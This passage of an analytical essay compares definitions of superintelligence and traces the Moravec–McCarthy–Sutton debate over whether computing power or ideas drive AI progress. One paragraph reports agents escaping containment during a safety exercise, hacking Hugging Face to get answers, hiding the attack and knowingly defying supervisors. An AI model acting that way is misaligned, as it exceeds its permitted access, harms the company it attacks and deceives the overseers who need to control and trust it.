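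Mark Zuckerberg's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, which Meta published in July 2025, moves further from the original meaning. He describes an assistant that knows its user well and helps that person achieve goals, be a better friend and grow into the person they want to be. He says whom the machine is for but sets no standard that it has to meet, so nobody could show whether Meta had succeeded in building one.

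Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" that can do whatever a person working at a computer can do. He requires less breadth than Bostrom, "most" fields rather than "virtually all", but he specifies what the system should be able to produce, including proofs of unsolved theorems and extremely good novels.

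### What lawmakers mean

A legal definition can determine who has to stop work and who might go to prison. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill defines an artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics: it can work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it can potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

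Under the bill's definition, a machine need only match people, so much of what other writers call AGI would count as superintelligence. But a highly intelligent machine that could not alter itself would not qualify, because the definition makes danger a requirement. The definition would have little practical effect, since the bill would not ban superintelligence. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing programme, whose work would include advising Congress on whether such systems might become superintelligent.

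The definition matters more in the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would ban superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September 2026, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. They raised that threshold before they introduced the bill on 23 September. Their release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the system to exceed human performance across "most domains".

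Under both the Senate and House versions, a system can also qualify by being capable of disempowering humanity. This is a test of power, and a system could meet it without general intelligence. A program that could only design a sufficiently deadly virus might count. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, both versions were in committee after the November 2026 midterm elections.

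The White House has given the word a meaning with no threshold. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the two terms mean the same thing for now, so "Super Intelligence" includes even a spam filter. The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition, which only Congress could adopt.

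The same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promises internal controls on its frontier models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. None of these promises depends on how a model compares with people. Trump said he chose the name because "the word super is the best word of all". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that "super intelligence" was already a term of art.

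### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Whom the machine must beat | At what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | practically every field | "much smarter" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | humans | virtually all domains of interest | greatly |
| *Universal Intelligence* | nobody | every computable environment, with more weight on simple ones | no threshold |
| Chalmers, AI++ | the most intelligent human | intelligence in general | as far as that human exceeds a mouse |
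| *Levels of AGI*, level 5 | every human | a wide range of tasks | any margin |
| *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* | a representative rational player | at least one game, with no losses elsewhere | any margin |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | teams of experts | every family of tasks tested | a statistically significant margin |
| *From AGI to ASI* | large groups of experts | virtually all tasks and domains | well beyond human-level AGI |
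| *Keep the Future Human* | collective human expertise | all domains | far |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | significantly |
| Suleyman | humans | all tasks | far |
| U.S. Senate bill, 2025 | humans | most domains or tasks, plus autonomy and self-modification | matching is enough |
| Sanders–Casar bill, as introduced | humans | most domains, or the power to disempower humanity | any margin |
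| White House order, 2026 | nobody | anything that counts as AI in US law | no threshold |

The "Whom" column probably matters most. The best individual human is a fixed and fairly modest target, whereas humanity as a whole includes every expert, library and laboratory, and any AI tools people have learned to use.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some critics think rewording the definition can't help, because "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He sees intelligence as many separate abilities, which different minds have in different proportions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could. Kelly concludes that there is no ladder with mice near the bottom, people higher up and superintelligence at the top. He expects AI to produce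 many new kinds of mind, each better than ours at some things and worse at others.

Kelly is right that there is no agreed way to add the abilities up. But a machine that beats a person at every ability is ahead however they are weighted. For example, if the machine scores 9, 8 and 7 on three abilities and the person scores 5 on each, any set of positive weights puts the machine in front. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" comes close to requiring superiority at everything, but "virtually" allows exceptions. If the machine is behind on those, the ranking can depend on the weights. Kelly's objection therefore works against comparisons between minds with mixed strengths, which most AI systems so far have had. It doesn't show that a machine couldn't beat people at everything, although Kelly also doubts that one could, because he thinks every design involves trade-offs.

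François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles for testing machine reasoning, made a related argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), that intelligence is always the ability to solve some particular kind of problem. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. He also argued that a brain gets most of its abilities from its body, its surroundings and the civilisation it grows up in, so a better brain alone would achieve much less than people expect.

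The theorem supports the objection less than it seems to, because most of the possible problems it averages over have no pattern, and no method can do better than guessing on those. The real world has a great deal of pattern, so a method that finds patterns can beat another across a huge range of real tasks. Legg and Hutter's weights are one way to take this into account, but they rely on Occam's razor. Chollet's point about surroundings is harder to dismiss, but it concerns how quickly a machine could become superintelligent and what it could then do. A machine could have learned everything it knows from human civilisation and still meet the definition of superintelligence.

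Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, objects to the word "general". He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that it seems general to us only because we don't notice the problems we can't think about. This is a good argument against calling a human-level machine "general" in any absolute sense but, as LeCun recognises, not against superintelligence. He expects machines eventually to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which would be enough to meet the 2014 definition because it covers only the domains that interest people.

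### Whether human minds are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. Computers are universal in a similar sense, since any ordinary computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that our ancestors crossed a threshold to this kind of universality and that there is no higher one. A machine could think faster than we do or remember more, but people can make up for that with computers of their own. If he is right, machines could not surpass us in the way we surpass chimpanzees, which are below the threshold.

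If Deutsch is right, quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense does not exist, though speed and collective superintelligence still could. Bostrom shares part of this view, since he allows that humans may have the same indirect reach as any superintelligence, given enough time.

The disagreement is mostly about how much it matters that humans could understand something in principle. Every line of a billion-line proof can be explained, but someone reading one line per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to finish it, and might no longer be able to follow the argument. Good explanations often make such proofs shorter, as Deutsch could reply, but nobody has shown that every important truth has an explanation short enough to follow in a human lifetime. Even where short explanations exist, a machine that found them a thousand times faster than humans would be just as important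 to everyone else, whether or not they could follow them afterwards.

### Power, and tasks with a ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who worry about superintelligence should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. Technology has enormously increased human power over a few thousand years, while human brains have hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare machines with people who have good tools, including AI tools, rather than with unaided people.

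Bostrom's definition is compatible with most of this, because it concerns only cognitive performance, not the power that results. The objection is to the further claim that a superintelligence would automatically be powerful. But technology comes from thinking, and a machine that was much better at inventing things could gain power the way people did.

Their other argument is that people already perform some tasks about as well as possible, because the outcome depends so heavily on chance or on information that nobody has. They gave two examples, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If many important tasks were like this, no machine could greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains, as the definition requires.

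Forecasting shows how such a ceiling could arise. A common way to grade a forecast is to take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and square it. Lower is better. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, the average score for a forecast f is:

0.21 + (f − 0.7)²

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who says 60% averages 0.22. The perfect forecaster's remaining error is due to chance, and greater intelligence can't reduce it without more information. The 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone with better information might know that the chance is really 90%, and the lowest possible average error would then be 0.09. A machine that reads far more than people do could reduce the minimum error in this way.

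In 2026 an AI system won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups, forecasting contests in which people also compete. AI can clearly now forecast at this level. But one contest leaves a lot of room for luck, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about teams of trained people, which usually forecast better than their members do alone. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect a machine to catch up with the best people and then stay close to them. A narrow win therefore fits their view almost as well as the opposite one, though a run of wins by growing margins would not fit theirs.

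The evidence on persuasion is much worse for them. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A lead that large over professionals means that human skill was nowhere near the limit for soliciting donations. This does not contradict the exact prediction, because giving to charity costs money but is not obviously against the giver's interests. Human skill at persuading people to hand their savings to a swindler might be harder to beat.

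### Whether any present system qualifies

Every AI system in use meets the White House's definition. The Sanders–Casar summary from early September is the next easiest to meet, since systems that match people across "a broad range" of tasks are easy to find. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. In their release, the sponsors do say that AI models can break into computers, create new viruses and automate AI research. But those three abilities fall far short of "most domains", and Sanders and Casar present the power to disempower humanity as something the bill would prevent. The stricter wording probably excludes present systems, though a court would have to decide what a domain is before anyone could be sure.

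Current models are not superintelligent by Bostrom's 2014 definition. *From AGI to ASI* described the models of mid-2026 as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" even for AGI. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* similarly said that an earlier generation could outperform the smartest humans in some very difficult competitions but still had serious weaknesses. Newer models have improved on both counts, and the results in persuasion and forecasting add two domains to their strengths. These results don't show that the models are superhuman in virtually all domains, as Bostrom's definition requires. The top general level in *Levels of AGI* would also remain empty.

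The hardest case to judge is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company to find answers for their assignment. They tried to hide the attack and acknowledged to one another that it went against their supervisors' instructions. This is evidence that such systems can operate autonomously and effectively, which is part of the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, but it doesn't show that they can modify themselves or match people across most domains. The attack counts against them under Bostrom's 1998 definition, which required general wisdom, because breaking into a company to do well in an exercise is a sign of poor judgement.

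## Moravec's case that computing power comes first

In the early 1970s, Moravec was working on computer vision at Stanford, trying to get a machine to judge depth by comparing different views of a scene. The laboratory's PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research, was far too slow to do even this in real time. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that doing the work of the whole nervous system was therefore even further out of reach.

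His 1976 essay made a general argument out of the experience. He spread the argument over several sections, but it comes to this:

1. Intelligence evolved separately in several kinds of animal, so it need not be very hard to build.
2. The most intelligent animals all have very large nervous systems.
3. The computers that AI researchers use are about a million times less powerful than a human nervous system.
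4. With enough power, crude methods work, and people can then improve them by experiment.

If all four are true, the quickest way to build an intelligent machine is to get much more powerful computers and try things out on them.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of vertebrates and molluscs was something like a hydra, a tiny water animal with a simple net of nerves, so octopuses and people evolved their large brains independently. Moravec describes a Jacques Cousteau film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus probes the bowl and goes back to its lair several times, then wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls.

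Birds are closer relatives of ours, but they do their most flexible learning with areas of the forebrain that mammals lack. Crows can see at a glance how many things are in a group of up to seven, while people manage three or four. Elephants whose owners put bells on them have worked out that they can stuff the bells with mud before stealing bananas at night.

These examples are good evidence that problem-solving did not evolve by a fluke. They are weaker evidence about human-level intelligence because, as Moravec admits, no other species has developed anything like our science and technology. He attributes the difference to culture, and thinks humans are probably not the most intelligent animals individually. On that view, a machine with the mind of an elephant might achieve a lot if it could learn from our civilisation. But if human brains have some special organisation that elephants'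 brains lack, then only the easier part of human intelligence has evolved several times.

Evolution also had about a billion years to work on the neuron. Moravec argues that engineers can work faster by designing in stages. Suppose a device has 30 parts, with two options for each. Trying every combination takes 2^30 trials, or about a billion. Designing three subassemblies of ten parts each takes 3 × 2^10 trials, or 3,072, plus some work to fit them together. The result will probably be bigger and less efficient than the best possible design, but that matters less when there is computing power to spare.

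The claim about large nervous systems is less well supported. Moravec says that a slow animal such as a slug gets by with a thousand neurons, a bee has about a million, vision that forms images takes a billion, and near-human intelligence takes a hundred billion. Yet he also ranks some birds with the highest mammals, though a whole crow weighs much less than a human brain. He credits elephants with brains six times the size of ours, which is consistent with his claim because he doesn't assume that we are cleverer than elephants. Bostrom looked at the same large animals and concluded that organisation must matter a great deal. Moravec's evidence doesn't show which of them is right, because nobody has a good way to test the intelligence of an animal such as a whale.

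### Two ways to get a million

Moravec estimated the gap between computers and brains in two ways. One compares the PDP-10 with the human visual system:

- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treats what the eye sends to the brain as an image of a million points, or pixels.
- The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image. He therefore credits it with a thousand operations per image.
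- The eye handles about ten images a second.

That makes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations a second, each on a million pixels. A typical operation is to subtract from each pixel the average of the pixels around it, which makes edges stand out. On a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, about a sixteenth of a million, this took a PDP-10 at least ten seconds, even with carefully handwritten code. A million pixels would take 160 seconds, so the computer's rate was 1/160 of an operation per second:

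10,000 ÷ (1/160) = 1,600,000

Moravec then allowed that a computer might not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture, so he divided his estimate by ten and rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s. This figure covers only vision, so the whole brain would need more. It also depends on his assumption that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina.

The other calculation uses information theory. Moravec defines a machine's computing power as the amount of information in its changes of state, per second. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely states, and each move takes t seconds, its power is:

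log₂(N) / t bits per second

He gives the human nervous system 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing, and each able to switch a thousand times a second. Then N is 2 multiplied by itself 40 billion times, so log₂(N) is 40 billion, and:

40 billion ÷ 0.001 = 4 × 10^13 bits per second

The PDP-10 carried out about a million instructions a second. Each instruction was one of 2^5 kinds and used one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 places in memory. That makes 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 bits per instruction, or 27 million bits per second. By this measure, the brain is about 1.5 million times more powerful. Moravec also calculated a lower figure for the computer, 8.5 million bits per second, because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result in a different order. This raises the ratio to 4.7 million. He rounds these ratios to "about a million."

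It is reassuring that the two methods roughly agree, but the information calculation measures the brain and the computer differently. Moravec counts every switch in the brain but counts instructions in the computer, and each instruction uses a great many switches. When he counts the computer's switches too, a processor with 100,000 devices that each switch in a ten-millionth of a second has a potential power of 10^12 bits per second, and the brain is only 40 times ahead. Moravec acknowledges that nearly all of the gap found by counting instructions comes from the inefficiency of running programs on a general-purpose machine, but replies that rewiring the machine for every new task would take far too long. This is reasonable, but it means that the gap depended partly on how people used their hardware.

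The measure also counts noise, so forty billion coins, each tossed a thousand times a second, would score as highly as a brain. Moravec avoids this problem by assuming that neurons do useful work, as biologists had found in the few small circuits they had mapped.

Moravec expected the gap to close quickly. About $1,000 would buy a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. Prices had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected them to fall a hundredfold in the next five, as microprocessors went into ovens and cars, and tenfold in the five after that. By 1986, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s. Much of the rest of the essay is a design for connecting them.

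### Why more power should lead to better methods

Computing power is no use without programs, and Moravec responds to this with an analogy to aeroplanes. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it. Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft struggled because their engines were too weak for their weight. Moravec says that "with enough power anything will fly", even a roof shingle, and that engineers can work out the finer points of lift and turbulence once they have some bad aeroplanes to learn from.

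Moravec thought people already knew brute-force solutions to most problems in AI but had no machine that could run them. Faster computers would let researchers try competing methods and keep whatever worked. They would also take over some of the work of programming and mathematics, so that clumsy early systems could help improve themselves. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that it starts well below human level.

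Moravec thought so few of his colleagues agreed partly because saying that the machines were hopelessly small might have made AI look impractical and cost it funding. He also detected some snobbery, since many leading researchers hoped to find the laws of intelligence as physicists find the laws of nature. He wondered where space travel would be if Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets. Moravec (1978) wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that the field wasn't even using the best machines available, since the largest scientific computers ran about a hundred times as fast as the PDP-10 model in his comparison.

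The history of flight supports Moravec's case less than he suggests. The Wright brothers tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and learned to steer a glider before they added an engine. A shingle with a big engine flies, but nobody can steer it. The analogy also assumes that a crude method exists that would work with enough power. In chess, a program can search through as many moves as time allows. It is much harder to say what the brute-force way to understand a story would have been in 1976, and McCarthy doubted whether anyone had the ideas for such things. Moravec would reply that people find these ideas by trying things, and that they can't try much on a slow machine.

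### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec redid his estimate for a book in 1988 and again for another in 1998. Both times he started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and robot vision programs already did something similar. These are the steps, as given by Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*:

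1. Each of the million fibres leaving the retina reports on one small patch of the image, signalling an edge or some movement there. That is a million detections per image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so an image takes 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
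4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second.

His estimates for the whole brain had risen a hundredfold since the 1970s. This is how he explained the changes in 2004:

| Estimate | What he measured | How he got to the whole brain | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | switching in the brain and in computer circuits | directly | 10^12 |
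| 1988 | edge and motion detection in the retina | by number of neurons | 10^13 |
| 1998 | edge and motion detection in the retina | by volume | 10^14 |

Moravec estimated the retina's computing power at a billion operations per second in both 1988 and 1998. He changed only the multiplier that scales this figure up to the whole brain, because he decided that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, so counting neurons would understate the brain's work.

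The multiplier matters even more than the table suggests. In 1998 Moravec gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, which is 1,000 times as many. Multiplying the retina's billion operations by that ratio gives 10^12, so his 1988 figure must have involved something besides those counts. Scaling by volume assumes that each neuron in the brain does as much work as a hundred in the retina, since it implies 1,000 instructions per second for each brain neuron and 10 for each retinal one. A bigger neuron may well do more, but we can't tell how much more from the retina.

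The retina's volume is uncertain as well. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full centimetre square, its volume would be 0.05 cubic centimetres, and his 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain would be only 30,000 times as large. For the brain to be 100,000 times as large, the retina would have to be about five and a half millimetres across.

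Moravec chose the retina partly because its job is straightforward compared with "the brain's other mysteries", which is also a good reason to doubt that the rest of the brain works the same way. If the retina does more than detect edges and motion, his figure is too low, but it could be too high for other parts of the brain. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) argues that evolution has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning for perhaps less than a hundred thousand. He concludes that we are not very good at reasoning in an absolute sense. If so, a machine might match us at it with much less computing power than the size of our brains implies.

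The estimate is also for efficient programs that do the job of about a thousand neurons at a time, not for a neuron-by-neuron copy. Moravec (1998) points out in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* that a real neuron can produce a thousand precisely timed pulses a second, and a thousand instructions are probably too few to simulate that. Somebody has to find the efficient programs first, so even the hardware estimate includes an assumption about software.

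Moravec uses memory to check his estimate that the brain's computing power is about 100 million MIPS. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which matches his estimate. But the one-byte figure is a guess, and he says the ratio in computers comes from customers wanting machines that respond at a comfortable speed. I expect a robot that deals with people would have a similar ratio whatever the brain's ratio is, so the check adds very little support.

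### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec thinks AI progress stalled while the computing power available to AI programs stood still and picked up when that power grew, as it should have if computing power was what AI lacked. Computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS, which he rates as barely the brainpower of an insect.

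According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, the computing power of AI researchers' machines stayed about the same from the mid-1960s until about 1990, because budgets per machine fell about as fast as computing got cheaper. In the mid-1960s, researchers had ten-million-dollar machines, thanks to American defence spending after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. They had million-dollar machines in the 1970s, had to settle for $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and were using $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. By 1990 a low-end personal computer provided 1 MIPS for $1,000, and there was no reason to buy anything smaller.

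After that, the power available to AI programs roughly doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to solve long-standing problems. Programs that read printed text relied on handmade rules for the shapes of letters at 10 MIPS, but could learn unusual typefaces from examples past 100 MIPS. In 1992 the program Sphinx II could transcribe continuous speech from any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words. In 1996 the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years, and few laboratories would have given up their only computer for that long.

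Moravec's most detailed example of the pattern is robot vision. In his experience, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complicated grey patch and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a rough sense of three-dimensional space. Finding objects in a cluttered bin took about an hour at 10 MIPS, so doing it in a few seconds would take 10,000 MIPS.

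The same history has other possible explanations. Poor results may have caused the shortage of computing as well as resulted from it, since Moravec says that the first reasoning and translation programs were disappointing and that support then became more moderate. Methods also changed in the 1990s, from rules that programmers wrote by hand to programs that learned from data. Sphinx II, for example, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers.

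Moravec would answer that learning needs fast machines, and the history of speech recognition mostly supports him. The statistical method behind Sphinx II was already winning competitions in the 1970s, but personal computers weren't fast enough for practical dictation programs until the 1990s. Computer chess also supports him. It was the main branch of AI that kept its access to the largest computers, because companies such as IBM wanted the publicity, and it improved steadily while other branches stalled for decades.

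Chess may be a special case, though, because a chess program can use extra speed directly to look further ahead. 1 MIPS was probably too little for most of what researchers were attempting during this period. That is a weaker claim than Moravec's, because it doesn't show that more computing power would have been enough without the new methods.

### Deep Blue and the factor of thirty

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and Moravec used the match to test his estimate. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so Deep Blue was doing the equivalent of:

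200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second

Moravec puts Deep Blue's computing power at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He argues that our brains did not evolve for chess, so Kasparov could plausibly apply only a thirtieth of his brain's power to the game. Since Kasparov and Deep Blue were nearly equal, Moravec says, the result supports his estimate of the brain's power from the retina.

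Deep Blue's match with Kasparov doesn't seem to support Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Nobody measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess, and Moravec chose the efficiency that makes his estimate agree with Deep Blue's power. If he had kept his 1988 estimate of 10^13 instructions per second, Deep Blue would have had about a third of the brain's power, and an efficiency of one third would have sounded just as plausible. By his own reckoning, an unaided person doing arithmetic manages less than one instruction per second. For a brain capable of 10^14, that is an efficiency below one in a hundred trillion. Efficiency can vary so widely that almost any result would have fitted his estimate.

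The match result is consistent even with an estimate of 10^12 for the brain's computing power. Kasparov would then have held his own against a machine with three times his brain's computing power, which is possible if he used his better. He certainly didn't examine 200 million positions a second, as the machine did. Two players can be equally good at chess while doing very different amounts of computing, so nobody can tell from the score of a match how much either of them did.

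The match is much better evidence for Moravec's claim about crude methods. Deep Blue's builders said that it had no intelligence, only a large store of openings and endings, scoring rules tuned with the help of grandmasters, and enough speed to look an average of fourteen half-moves ahead. Kasparov nevertheless reported signs of an "alien intelligence" in its play. Moravec attributes forty years of progress in chess to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of lines of play a machine could explore, but he doesn't say how much each contributed.

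### The rising flood

Moravec expected other skills to follow chess, and he pictured skills as a landscape that computing power slowly floods. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. The flood covered the lowlands around 1950 and had reached the foothills by 1998. He thought the peaks would be flooded within another half century.

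The order is surprising because most people find chess harder than walking. Moravec had seen the reason in the 1970s, when reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen but robot arms took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Seeing and moving feel easy because large, well-organised parts of the brain do them. AI researchers call this mismatch between what is easy for people and what is easy for computers Moravec's paradox. In 1991 he estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

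The landscape explains the past well, but it is less useful for forecasting. A skill's height has to mean the computing power a machine needs to match people at it, which nobody can measure until a machine has done so. The landscape also leaves out that better methods can reduce the computing power a skill requires. Some of the heights already look wrong. Moravec put social interaction among the highest peaks, but AI now does better than professional canvassers at persuading people to give money to charity.

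### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known modern version of Moravec's view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton argues that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that use computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". The lesson is bitter because researchers who build their knowledge of a problem into their programs are repeatedly outperformed by those who don't.

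Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed. Suppose a team builds its knowledge of chess into a program, and this helps as much as a computer ten times faster would. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a rival program that improves with computing power alone will catch up in five years. The team could add more knowledge, but that takes more work each time, and the added complexity can make the program worse at using faster machines.

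He gives four examples. In chess, deep search beat programs that tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened twenty years later in Go, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers have dropped handmade detectors for edges and other features in favour of neural networks that learn from data.

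Sutton adds advice that Moravec's 1976 argument lacked about how to use the computing power. He recommends search and learning, because both seem to keep improving as they get more of it. Moravec was much less definite, expecting researchers to try many schemes and see what worked. In 1991 he listed neural networks among the fads that produce simple demonstrations and then get stuck on real problems. He was right that faster machines would make a difference, but he misjudged one of the methods that would benefit most. That mistake is compatible with his support for experiment, but it shows that we can't tell from an estimate of computing power which method will work.

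Sutton also leaves out the part of Moravec's case that is easiest to check. He doesn't estimate how much computing a mind needs, compare machines with brains or predict a date. He claims only that general methods beat the other approach "in the long run" as computing gets cheaper. That is difficult to refute, because a general method that is losing today may just need more time.

Sutton's examples are real and important, but he selected them, and he doesn't discuss general methods that received plenty of computing and still failed. The examples also involve more ideas than he suggests in his summary. Someone had to invent learning by self-play, and the vision networks he praises have some knowledge about images built in, such as the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. Sutton objects to ideas about the content of minds but is enthusiastic about ideas for learning,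 which puts him closer to McCarthy than the popular version of his essay implies. In *O homem que ensinou a IA a aprender*, an interview that IBM published in Portuguese, he says that more computing helps but is not the central ingredient of intelligence.

### What Sutton says about language models

Many people have used *The Bitter Lesson* to justify training ever larger language models. When Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Sutton in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Sutton was not convinced that the models are an example of the methods it favors. They use enormous amounts of computing, but they are also trained on enormous amounts of human knowledge in the form of text. He expected them to reach the limits of that text and be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience. Language models would then be another case of the pattern described in *The Bitter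 Lesson*, in which methods that rely on human knowledge lose to methods that make better use of computing.

Sutton's deeper objection is that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen as a result of its own actions. Because it has no goal in the outside world, he argued, there is no way to judge whether it chose well. Patel replied that developers could start with a language model and then train it by trial and error, which had already produced models that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because a system can work out the consequences of assumptions by computing, but has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He granted that people could always start from human knowledge and add the scalable methods afterwards, but said this had always turned out badly in practice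 because researchers got stuck in the approach they started with.

In the same interview he admitted that the success of neural networks with language had surprised him. He also described the bitter lesson as an observation about seventy years of history that need not hold for the next seventy, which is a more modest claim than many of his readers make for it.

Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and his co-founder call synthetic data, which programs generate to train other programs, "a big mistake". They are aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, so their plan does not rely mainly on raw computing power. Sutton seems to think the main thing missing is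 a learning algorithm that can absorb new knowledge without overwriting the old.

Language models may fit Sutton's lesson better than he allows. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones, and that ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation. But he accepts that some systems can make true discoveries. His examples include AlphaProof, which can check its mathematical proofs formally, and Claude Code, a programming tool that can run its own code to see whether it works. Claude Code is a language model with tools and tests added. It began with human text and went on to search and feedback, the route that Patel proposed and that Sutton said had always turned out badly.

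## The case that ideas and algorithms come first

### McCarthy's page of objections

McCarthy answered Moravec's essay in May 1976 with a page of brief notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. Four of his claims bear on the dispute:

- There is "no guarantee" that the field's current ideas could produce human-level intelligence or vision, even with a billion times the processing power. That is a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for.
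- The computers of 1976, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and "perhaps" human-level vision.
- Moravec's statement that people already know brute-force solutions to most AI problems is "simply false".
- The shortest path to AI may still include Moravec's million-fold increase.

The claim about current ideas could be true without the claim about existing computers, and vice versa. The ideas of 1976 might have worked on an enormous machine, and better ideas might have worked on a small one. Or the ideas may have been inadequate and the computers too small.

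McCarthy concedes a lot in his remark about the shortest path. Moravec was mostly giving practical advice, and if the shortest path includes much faster computers, researchers should get them, even if a brilliant enough programmer could do without them. The two men's remaining disagreement is over whether faster computers would be enough.

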